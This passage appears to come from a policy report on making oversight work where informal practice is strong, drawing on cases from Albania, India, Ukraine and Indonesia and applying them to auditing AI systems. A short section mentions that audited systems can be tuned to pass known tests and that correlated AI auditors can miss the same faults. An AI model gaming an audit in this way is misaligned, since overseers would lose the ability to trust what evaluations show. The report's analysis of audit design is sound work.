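Both countries had capable civil society groups, but only the Serbian commissioner acted on what they found. A ministry can dismiss an activist's legal opinion more easily than the same opinion from the state's own authority. In Georgia, the groups that might have continued the work after the Service closed came under attack. In August 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, the authorities froze the accounts of seven organisations, including IDFI and the Social Justice Center.

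Timing may matter as much as any of these. Serbia's commissioner first ruled on a document about a planned system, before the mass protests of recent years. Georgia's Service would have had to rule against methods the government was using every day to contain the largest protests in decades. Two cases are too few to separate these influences. The Serbian commissioner might have been just as cautious in the Georgian Service's position.

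Serbia's commissioner did not keep the software out of the ministry, but because the draft laws failed, a Serbian who could prove that the police had used FindFace to identify them could argue in court that no law allowed it. They would first have to find out that the police had used it, and the ministry does not publish that. Georgians have had a harder case since February 2025, because they must show that the law itself violates their rights.

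## Can software remove the discretion on which informal practice depends?

Informal practice depends on discretion, which is an official's freedom to choose between several decisions in a particular case. A clerk who can drop a fraud flag can spare the governor's cousin, and an inspector who chooses which companies to visit can avoid one owned by a patron. Some governments hope to prevent this by handing the decision to software, which has no personal ties or career interests. If a program applied the written rule to everyone, an unwritten rule about whom to leave alone could not change the outcome.

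In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how automation moved discretion from officials to system designers, drawing on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once decided such cases one by one. After automation, computers handled nearly all of them, and the people who turned the law into code had the most influence.

Suppose the ministry in the invented welfare office takes away the clerks' power to drop flags, so that flagged payments stop automatically. The governor can no longer ask a clerk to drop the cousin's flag, but can ask other people for help. Whoever chooses the data can leave out the land register that would reveal the cousin's second house. Whoever sets the exceptions can create a protected category of claimants. The system's operator can delete a flag, and the minister can suspend the program in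 the district until after the election. All of these can pass for technical or administrative decisions, and a claimant is unlikely to hear about any of them.

When discretion moves from a hundred clerks to the operator of a software system, the clerks can no longer do small favours for acquaintances, but a governor who knows the operator may find a favour easier to arrange than before.

### Albania's virtual minister

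In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, a computer-generated figure, as minister for public procurement. AP quoted him as saying that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva's *In Albania, developers of the first virtual AI minister*, which relays a New York Times report, gives the reasoning that an AI has no personal interests or relatives.

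Diella's actual work has been more modest. Nicole Anliker reports in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that it began as a chatbot that answered citizens' questions and guided them through online services, and later acquired a face and a voice. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems and reports directly to Rama, developed it with Microsoft. The German broadcaster DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or how people supervised it. A lawyer told DW that Albania's constitution provides no basis for an AI minister, because a minister is a person who answers to citizens. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running Diella.

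More than a year after the appointment, there seems to be no public record of a tender that Diella has evaluated or awarded. In November 2026 it presented a procurement reform in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. In a speech on the same reform, transcribed in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage, from drafting technical specifications and calculating maximum prices to examining bids. It would also assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders would no longer have to collect certificates. The economy minister has set a target of next autumn, apparently meaning 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike,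 ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Kokonozi's (2026) *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* announced a second virtual procurement assistant, called Gjoni.

The government's summary of the reform adds that people will still make the decisions. This is a sensible safeguard against a program's mistakes, but it gives up the original promise of removing discretion, because those people could still favor their relatives.

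### What the AKSHI case is about

In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, moved against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports measures against eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

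Prosecutors have examined 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. They allege that the network chose winners in advance, inflated tender values and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Several of the contracts went through procedures classified as state secrets. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors also suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 over appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

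No court has ruled on these allegations. Nobody had been indicted by mid-August 2026, and no trial seems to have been reported since. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case later that month. In October, Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported that a former head of the intelligence service was also under house arrest. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* of 3 November, the High Court replaced the former AKSHI director's house arrest with a duty to report twice a month, but she remained under investigation, without a passport and unable to leave the country.

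If the allegations are true, software that evaluated bids would have prevented little of this. Suppose a fair price for a contract is 70, an official sets the ceiling at 100, and threats drive away every bidder but one, who offers 98. The fraud has already taken place by the time a program ranks the valid bids by price, and the program will correctly choose the only one it has. Software might help by comparing the ceiling with what other buyers paid, but it would need records of honest purchases. It also can't compare contracts that officials have kept out of the database as state secrets.

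Rama defends Albania's record with figures that deserve some weight. Negotiated procedures without prior publication fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025 only 23% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. But these figures count procedures and contracts regardless of value, and the 19 procedures at AKSHI had an average ceiling of about €3 million. A low share of single bids doesn't rule out rigging either, since a chosen winner can arrange for a friendly company to submit a losing bid.

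### Excused absences in Udaipur

The best evidence on how officials undo an accurate monitoring system comes from rural health care in India, where the technology was a time clock rather than AI. An earlier survey in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, had found the smallest government health centres closed for 56% of their opening hours. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster tested a remedy with the district health administration and Seva Mandir, a local non-governmental organisation, and described the test in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008).

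The researchers randomly assigned health centres to a monitored group or a comparison group. In the monitored centres, the nurse had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day, using a machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir collected the records and passed them to the administration, which had agreed that a nurse absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for her absences, and would face suspension if it happened again. The researchers measured attendance separately through unannounced visits, so they didn't have to rely on the stamps.

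The system worked very well for about six months. Nurses in the monitored centres were present about 60% of the time, twice the rate in the others. The difference then shrank, and sixteen months after the start it had disappeared. By then, nurses in both groups were absent more than 60% of the time.

Nurses could avoid pay cuts without anyone tampering with the machines. The rules allowed for "exempt days", on which a nurse had official work elsewhere, such as a meeting or a survey, and the local health administration let nurses claim more and more of them. A nurse who misses eight of 12 monitored days, or 67%, loses pay. If her superiors excuse five of those absences, only three count against her, which is at most 43% of the remaining days. Her attendance is the same in both cases, and the only inaccurate part of the record is the reason given for the excused absences.

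Some exempt days were surely genuine, because rural nurses do attend meetings and vaccination campaigns. But this does not explain why the claims grew as the penalties began to hurt, or why attendance fell back to the level of the unmonitored centres. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation too, since the same administration had enforced the rule for months with the same equipment. It apparently lost the will to continue, though some of its levels may never have had it. The unwritten understanding that nurses could stay away survived, with absences now recorded as exempt days.

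### Fingerprints in Karnataka

A later experiment in the southern Indian state of Karnataka tried stronger technology. Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna report in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2017) on a system that the state government had itself initiated. Of the 322 primary health centres in the study, 140 were chosen at random to receive fingerprint readers that sent attendance data to state officials. Fingerprint readers make it harder for staff to sign in for an absent colleague than a stamped register does.

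Attendance among medical staff rose by 15% relative to the comparison centres. The gain came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, while doctors' attendance hardly changed. Doctors have the best bargaining position, because they are the hardest staff for a rural centre to replace and many have private practices to go to.

Officials also made little use of the data. They were reluctant to deduct leave or discipline staff because they feared discord. Dhaliwal and Hanna attribute this to an implicit deal between the state and its rural staff, not simply to bad faith. Staff accepted poor postings partly because nobody enforced the hours. Centres with the readers did have more difficulty recruiting nurses, pharmacists and technicians. In the terms used earlier, the deal looks like an accommodating institution, and it also kept the centres staffed.

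| | Udaipur | Karnataka |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Time-stamped register | Fingerprint reader |
| Who collected the data | A non-governmental organisation | The state |
| First effect | Attendance roughly doubled | Attendance rose by 15% |
| What weakened it | Superiors excused absences | Officials seldom acted on the data |
| Outcome | No effect after 16 months | A modest gain, but not among doctors |

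The Karnataka result is more encouraging. Dhaliwal and Hanna found fewer babies with low birth weight in the areas with monitored centres, but more women there gave birth in hospitals outside the scheme, so it is hard to say exactly what helped. Staff may have attended more often simply because someone might one day use the record. That would be a useful form of suspended punishment, and it probably works only while staff don't know how rarely anyone checks.

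### Which judges are in the draw

Several post-communist states introduced software that assigns cases to judges at random, to stop court presidents from choosing who hears each case. A president who can choose can give sensitive cases to a judge likely to comply, which makes telephone law, the informal instruction of judges, much easier to practise.

Bulgarian courts assigned cases at random using a program called LawChoice, which ran on their own computers. In November 2014 a scandal broke out over how the Sofia City Court had assigned the insolvency case of Corporate Commercial Bank, a large bank that had collapsed that summer. An expert examination for the Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the judiciary, found that the software did not adequately protect the draw against manipulation, and Bulgaria introduced a centralised system in October 2015. Because the old program allowed changes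 that left no trace, it is hard to establish how often anyone manipulated the draw, or whether a particular court president did.

A random draw is fair only among the judges who take part in it. Suppose a court has ten suitable judges and a powerful company wants one of them in particular. A draw among all ten gives the company a 10% chance of getting that judge. If an administrator first excludes eight of the others by recording them as overworked or on leave, the chance rises to 50%, even though the software still works correctly.

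Ukrainian litigants tried to choose their judges without help from inside the court. They filed the same claim several times, waited to see which judges the system assigned, and dropped every claim except the one before the judge they wanted. With ten filings and ten judges, the chance of drawing the preferred judge at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 20 filings it is 88%. Since December 2017, Ukraine's procedural codes have expressly listed this as an abuse of procedural rights, and judges can refuse to hear such claims. A separate article of the criminal code punishes unlawful interference with the courts' automated system. Lawmakers needed these rules because people kept trying to choose their judges after assignment was automated.

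Random assignment can still do some good after such repairs. An opponent can find ten identical filings, while a court president's private choice of judge leaves no record. Random assignment also makes it harder to arrange the matter in advance, but it cannot protect the judge once the case has arrived, because a mayor can still telephone whoever the program picks.

### Prozorro

Ukraine also has the most persuasive example of software reducing improper discretion. After the 2014 revolution, volunteers from business, technology and civil society built an online procurement system called Prozorro, a play on the Ukrainian word for "transparently". It began as a pilot in 2015 and became compulsory for public buyers in August 2016.

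A buyer publishes a tender in a central database, and suppliers bid through competing private websites connected to it. In the standard procedure, suppliers then take part in a three-round online auction, where they can lower their prices. Afterwards anyone can see the bids, including the losing ones, and the documents behind the decision. A buyer can no longer secretly discard a bid or open one early. The companies that run the websites earn fees from bidders, so they have a commercial reason to attract suppliers that used to stay away.

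The government's early claims of large savings are weak evidence, because they compared the contract price with the buyer's own estimate. If an official estimates 120 for something worth 100 and then pays 105, the system records a saving of 15 on a purchase that cost 5 too much. *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (2019), by Andriy Kovalchuk, Charles Kenny and Mallika Snyder, provides a better test by comparing competitive tenders before and after the reform. It found some evidence of more bidders, lower costs and faster contracting. Because these results cover only competitive tenders, they can't show what happened to purchases that officials kept out of competition.

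In November 2016 the Ukrainian branch of Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, launched a companion platform called Dozorro. Suppliers and citizens can comment on tenders there, and local groups investigate suspicious ones, complain to the buyer and pass cases to auditors or the police. The groups often find specifications that fit only one product and buyers who reject the cheapest bid over a trivial paperwork error.

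Dozorro later added AI. Transparency International Ukraine announced in 2018 that about 20 experts had assessed some 3,500 tenders to train a program to find suspicious ones. It said the program found 26% more tenders with an unjustified choice of winner than ordinary risk indicators did, and 37% more with an unjustified rejection of a bidder. But a flag has no legal force. Buyers correct some tenders and ignore complaints about others, and the monitors cannot cancel a contract themselves.

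Officials who wanted to avoid competition looked for ways around the system. Under the 2016 rules, goods and services worth less than 200,000 hryvnias did not need a full tender, so a buyer could divide a 500,000-hryvnia purchase into three contracts of about 167,000 each. Companies could also collude, and Ukraine's competition authority has repeatedly caught supposed rivals submitting bids from the same internet address. Prozorro's records helped expose these practices but did not make them impossible.

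The war hid a much larger part of public spending. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the government let public buyers contract directly with suppliers, and it restored competitive tendering for most buyers that October. Military purchases stayed largely hidden. In January 2023 the journalist Yuriy Nikolov revealed a confidential food contract under which the defence ministry was to pay 17 hryvnias for an egg that cost about seven in Kyiv's shops. Anybody could have found the price a school canteen paid online. The ministry denied wrongdoing and blamed a technical error, but a deputy minister resigned, and parliament then required the ministry to publish prices for such goods.

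### The choices that remain

Buyers who use Prozorro still write the specifications and reject bids, and its designers never claimed that the software had no patrons. But competing bidders can watch buyers make these decisions. A losing bidder has the knowledge to recognise a rigged specification and a financial reason to complain. Patients in Udaipur also had an interest in whether the nurse came, but the attendance records went to an administration that preferred to excuse her. Open data alone won't protect losing bidders who withdraw their complaints because they fear violence, as the allegations at AKSHI illustrate.

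| Official's choice | Effect of software | Where discretion remains |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a late bid or open one early | Largely removed | Moving the deadline for everyone |
| Record an absent worker as present | Largely removed by fingerprints | Excusing the absence |
| Pick the judge for a case | Removed within an honest draw | Deciding who is in the draw, or filing again |
| Prefer a dearer bid | Reduced by an open auction | Writing the specification, rejecting the cheapest bidder |
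| Decide whether a purchase needs a tender | Relocated | Splitting contracts, declaring secrecy or urgency |
| Judge whether a risk is acceptable | Relocated to designers | Choosing the data and the threshold |
| Punish a violator | Hardly affected | Superiors, prosecutors and courts |

Software removes discretion most reliably from steps that are frequent, simple and easy to check, such as recording when a document arrived. Much petty corruption depends on discretion in steps like these, and automating them is worthwhile even where powerful people can still override the rules. Software works badly for standards that need judgement. A program can check whether a ministry has submitted an impact assessment for its AI system, but checking whether the assessment is honest requires facts about the system that the ministry itself supplies.

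Automation also tends to concentrate the remaining discretion. One central list of exceptions is easier to inspect than the habits of a hundred clerks, so an independent auditor with access to it could do in a week what used to take years of fieldwork. But without such an auditor, a patron has to win over only the person who keeps the list. Albania plans to run its new procurement system through a central purchasing body and an assistant built by an agency that answers to the prime minister. The effect will depend largely on whether outsiders can see who changed a specification, a price ceiling or a rule, and when.

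In any automated oversight system, the number of exceptions is therefore more informative than the number of cases processed. In Udaipur, a monthly count of the exempt days each superior had approved would have revealed the problem well before attendance collapsed. The equivalent for an AI regulator would be a list of every system that a ministry had exempted from review, with the name of the official who signed the exemption and the reason given.

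## How can audits and inspections be made to tell the truth?

A list of the AI systems that a ministry has exempted from review is useful only if someone checks that it is complete. Regulators with few staff often leave such checks to third-party auditors, who are outside both the regulator and the organisation being inspected. These auditors may lack the skill to find faults or have a reason to hide them. The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in India and road building in Indonesia, not from AI.

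### Why auditors report compliance

An organisation that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to please the client. An auditor known for strictness may find few clients. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) notes that most third-party audits of algorithms are paid for this way. In Kazakhstan, owners of AI systems also arrange their own audits when they want a place on a trusted list.

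Paying auditors a fixed fee whatever they find does not solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may still expect future work to depend on a favourable finding.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state pollution board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

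The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, an auditor would have lost about 16,000 rupees by taking every measurement but could keep most of the fee by making up the readings.

A false report also carried little risk. The board's officials thought the audits were unreliable and hardly reviewed them, which gave auditors even less reason to measure anything. Plant owners sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up, but they lost. Gujarat's oversight was ceremonial, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the information it produced was unreliable.

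### The Gujarat audit experiment

The researchers and the board then tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

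Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| Result | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
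| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Auditors in the old system reported most plants as narrowly compliant, presumably because a very low reading would have looked odd and a high one would have lost them a client. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

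About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because they released less into the water. The result depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The heaviest polluters had made the cuts, and many of them probably still exceeded the limit.

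The worst polluters had good reason to act first, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was just above the limit. Honest reports worked in Gujarat because the board was willing to punish the worst offenders once it had reliable information. In Udaipur, where superiors began to excuse the nurses' absences, accurate records eventually had no effect.

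The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because all the treated plants received the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

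### Inspectors who choose where to go

If audits are false, a government might instead send more of its own inspectors to randomly chosen factories, so that nobody can steer them away from a friend's. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the same pollution board. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

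Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits that officials chose themselves. When it chose for itself, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the board had poor information about the plants.

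Inspectors learn things that no formula contains, such as neighbours' complaints about the smell or which manager switches off the filters at night. Suppose ten of 100 plants pollute very heavily and an agency can make 20 visits. A random draw would reach two of the ten on average, while an inspector with good local knowledge might reach six. Kang and Silveira's (2018) model of water-rule enforcement in California similarly predicts that treating all dischargers alike would lead to more violations.

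A corrupt inspector can use the same knowledge to choose which plants to avoid. Neither study shows that discretion is safe in a patronal system, where the heaviest polluter may also have the best connections. A regulator can keep most of the benefit of discretion and still expose favouritism if it leaves most visits to inspectors' judgement and assigns the rest at random.

For example, suppose half the companies in a country have political connections, and the regulator makes 100 random visits and 100 of its own choosing. On the random visits, inspectors find violations at 20 of 50 connected companies and 20 of 50 others. If only five of the 100 chosen visits went to connected companies, inspectors could not defend their choices by saying that those companies were cleaner. Testing for equal treatment requires this evidence on violations, which a biased agency's own files cannot provide.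 Random visits can provide it only if inspectors report honestly.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared government audits with supervision by ordinary people across 608 villages in Java. Each village was about to surface a road with money from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800 and built the road itself, under a team the villagers had elected.

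To find out how much money went missing, Olken's engineers dug up samples of each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what the road should have cost, then compared that figure with the village's accounts. Some material always gets lost in construction, so they built four short test roads to learn how much loss was normal.

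Before construction began, officials told a random group of villages that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit them, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. In other randomly chosen villages, the researchers gave out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the construction team had to account for its spending. Another group received invitations with anonymous comment forms, and someone read out a summary of the comments at each meeting. The invitations mattered because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally decides whom to invite.

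| Measure | Missing share of road spending without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | 28% | 19% |
| Invitations | 25% | 23% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25% | 23% |

Making audits certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since the engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than the rest.

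The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40% and reduced missing wages, but they had no clear effect on the total amount missing. Village teams often persuaded people to work unpaid and then charged the project for their labour, so workers who attended had money to recover. Nobody had the same personal reason to count lorryloads of gravel, and labour made up only about a fifth of the cost. The comment forms reduced losses only where schools handed them out, which kept the village government from passing them to its supporters.

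Olken's comparison may understate the effect of villagers' participation. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed his data in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that participation had a large effect in villages where an audit was not guaranteed and none where it was. They argue that people make less effort to watch officials when they expect the government to do it. If they are right, public participation is most useful where nobody expects a serious audit, as in many of the states that have recently adopted AI laws.

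Officials who expected an audit seem to have profited by giving jobs to relatives instead. The auditors checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. On average, 30% of all households had such work. Olken calls this suggestive evidence that nepotism replaced theft. The officials may also have wanted workers they could trust because the road would be inspected.

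Nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but it was usually procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt. These faults tended to go with larger losses, so the auditors were not simply inventing them. But a missing receipt does not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted.

### Designing an AI audit that is hard to buy

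The invented welfare ministry must have its fraud-flagging algorithm audited, and its officials want a favourable report. The following design, borrowed mostly from Gujarat, shows how these results might apply to the ministry.

| Decision | Design | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the auditor? | A body outside the ministry draws from all qualified auditors, in public | Keep strict firms off the list of qualified auditors |
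| Who pays? | A central fund pays a flat rate that covers the full work | Delay payment to auditors who find faults |
| Which tests does a second team repeat? | A random fifth of all audits, unannounced and with new test cases | Refuse access, or win over the second team |
| What does the regulator publish? | The auditor's name, the version of the system, the methods and both sets of results | Declare the system secret |
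| What follows a false report? | The auditor leaves the list, and others redo its recent audits | Treat every false report as an honest mistake |

Each part depends on the others. If the ministry could choose its auditor, auditors known to be lenient would still get work, however much the central fund paid them. If nobody repeated the tests, a randomly assigned auditor could take the fee without doing the audit. Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. In the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, but a small country might have only three that can test an AI system, and all three may depend on government contracts.

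The expected penalty for a false report has to exceed what an auditor can earn by writing one. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 on each audit and does 15 a year, and the owner of a system offers 30 for a false report. A second team repeats one audit in five and detects four out of five of the false reports it checks, so the chance of exposure is 16%. A one-year ban would cost the auditor 150, which makes the expected loss 24, less than the 30 the owner is offering.

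A two-year ban would raise the expected loss to 48 and deter an auditor from selling one report. But an auditor who sold all 15 would gain 450 and lose at most 300, so auditors who lie repeatedly need to be banned permanently. Higher fees also help, because if the profit on each audit were 20, even a one-year ban would carry an expected loss of 48. Gujarat's higher pay may have worked partly by giving auditors something to lose, but without repeat measurements they could have kept the extra money without reporting honestly.

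The Indonesian results suggest how to divide the work between auditors and the public. Claimants will notice when their own payments stop, and they have a strong reason to complain, but few will ask how the ministry chose its training data. Complaints can reveal individual errors, while auditors examine what claimants can't see. Auditors who check only that the ministry's forms are complete will mostly find missing signatures, so they need to run test claims through the system and compare the results with the correct decisions.

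Ministry officials may also shift their favours to something the audit doesn't cover. If auditors test only the algorithm, an official can still protect a governor's cousin through the list of exceptions. The audit should therefore cover the exceptions and the people who can change them, and auditors should vary their questions from year to year.

Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding for audits of the most advanced AI systems, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well each one works. They also want standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

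### Where the comparison with pollution weakens

In both experiments, a stronger body checked weaker ones. Gujarat's board could disconnect a textile plant, and Indonesia's central government could embarrass a village head. Neither study tested whether auditors would report honestly on a powerful ministry. A central fund gives an auditor little independence from a ministry if the ministry's own government controls the fund. An automatic levy on all owners of high-risk systems would at least mean that no minister had to approve the fee for an unwelcome report.

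An AI system can also change between the audit and the repeat test. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, invalidating earlier results, and have switched to weaker versions without notice when demand was high. They think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and lapse when these change.

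A dishonest auditor could blame a model update for any difference between the two sets of results. If the ministry holds the model itself, the auditor can rule out this excuse by depositing a sealed copy with the regulator. The second team can then run the same claims through the same model, which is a more exact check than returning to a chimney ten days later. The regulator must also make sure that the ministry still uses the sealed version, which it can do by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the whole content of a file. A cruder check, such as comparing file lengths, can miss most changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements of 298 web pages that had changed, of which 294 had kept the same length.

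This does not work if the ministry rents a model that runs on a foreign company's computers. The regulator would then need the supplier's cooperation or would have to regularly repeat a set of tests kept hidden from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the system to pass. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem because auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for that day.

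Fairness is harder to measure than pollution because there is no single measure of it. Suppose the welfare algorithm examines 1,000 claims from a city and 1,000 from the countryside, and 200 of the city claims and 100 of the rural claims are fraudulent.

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (9%) |
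| Flags that are correct | 160 of 320 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |

The algorithm catches the same share of fraud in both places, and half its flags are correct in both, so an auditor could call it fair. Another auditor could point out, also correctly, that an honest person in the city is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other place. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that an imperfect system can't equalise all these rates when fraud is more common in one group than another. An auditor who wants to please the ministry can therefore choose the most favourable measure without inventing any numbers. The regulator can limit this by fixing the measures before the audit and publishing the results for all of them, but it still has to decide which kind of unfairness the law forbids.

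Agencies short of staff may want to use AI systems as auditors, but these can share the faults of the systems they examine. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a formula from statistics to estimate the effect. If *n* auditors miss faults with a correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten AI auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above two. An auditor that runs on the same underlying model as the welfare algorithm could overlook the same errors, even if an independent company operates it.

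Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. In their model, a conventional internal audit that uses a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's own logs finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have found. That figure is based on assumed values, not observed audits.

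Neither their model nor the proposals of Brundage and colleagues are based on a field experiment with AI audits. A regulator could run one fairly cheaply. It could let half of the owners hire their own auditors and pick auditors at random for the rest, then have a second team repeat a sample of tests in both groups. It would have to do this in the first years of the audit duty, before all the owners settle on an auditor they like.

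## Who or what can make oversight bite?

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the pollution board was willing to cut off the worst polluters' utilities. An AI regulator also needs the power and the will to act on an honest report, even one about a ministry. In states where informal practice is strong, real enforcement has come from protected agencies, foreign institutions that attach conditions to money or membership, courts that hear complaints, and groups in society that help inspectors. Most of the evidence concerns corruption, labour law and pollution rather than AI, though a Kenyan case about iris scans comes close.

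### Enforcement enclaves

Weak states usually contain a few offices that work well, which researchers call pockets of effectiveness. Nigeria's food and drug agency became one in the early 2000s under Dora Akunyili, who replaced corrupt staff and raided markets that sold fake medicines. Gunmen shot at her car in 2003. The agency is a case study in *The Politics of Public Sector Performance* (2014), edited by Michael Roll. An enforcement enclave is an office like this one, which applies the law in a state where most offices do not.

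Erin Metz McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), a study centred on Ghana, explains such offices largely by the people in them. It describes small groups of committed officials inside ordinary ministries who worked closely together and made diligence the norm, which is a complementary informal rule in the terms used earlier. *Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-Building and Development in Africa* (2023), edited by Sam Hickey, gives more weight to rulers. The effective agencies it covers are mainly finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities, which rulers need to stay in power. An AI regulator brings in little money and may embarrass ministries, so a ruler has less reason to protect it.

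Albania tried to create an enclave that did not depend on a ruler's goodwill. It began by vetting every serving judge and prosecutor. Two special bodies examined their assets, professional competence and possible links to organised crime (European Court of Human Rights, *Nikehasani v. Albania*, 2022). The vetting took nine years and ended in March 2026. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report*, 456 of 804 cases (57%) ended in dismissal or termination.

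The special prosecution structure, SPAK, which is also investigating the alleged network at AKSHI, has its own investigators and brings its cases before special courts. Its founding law, the Assembly of the Republic of Albania's *On the Organization and Functioning of Institutions for Combating Corruption* (2016), protects its prosecutors by having a prosecutorial council appoint them for nine years and by barring superiors from instructing them on the substance of a case. They can lose their posts early only if the High Inspector of Justice requests disciplinary proceedings. In return, they and their close relatives must agree to periodic checks of their bank accounts and telecommunications. If carried out, these checks could make telephone law riskier.

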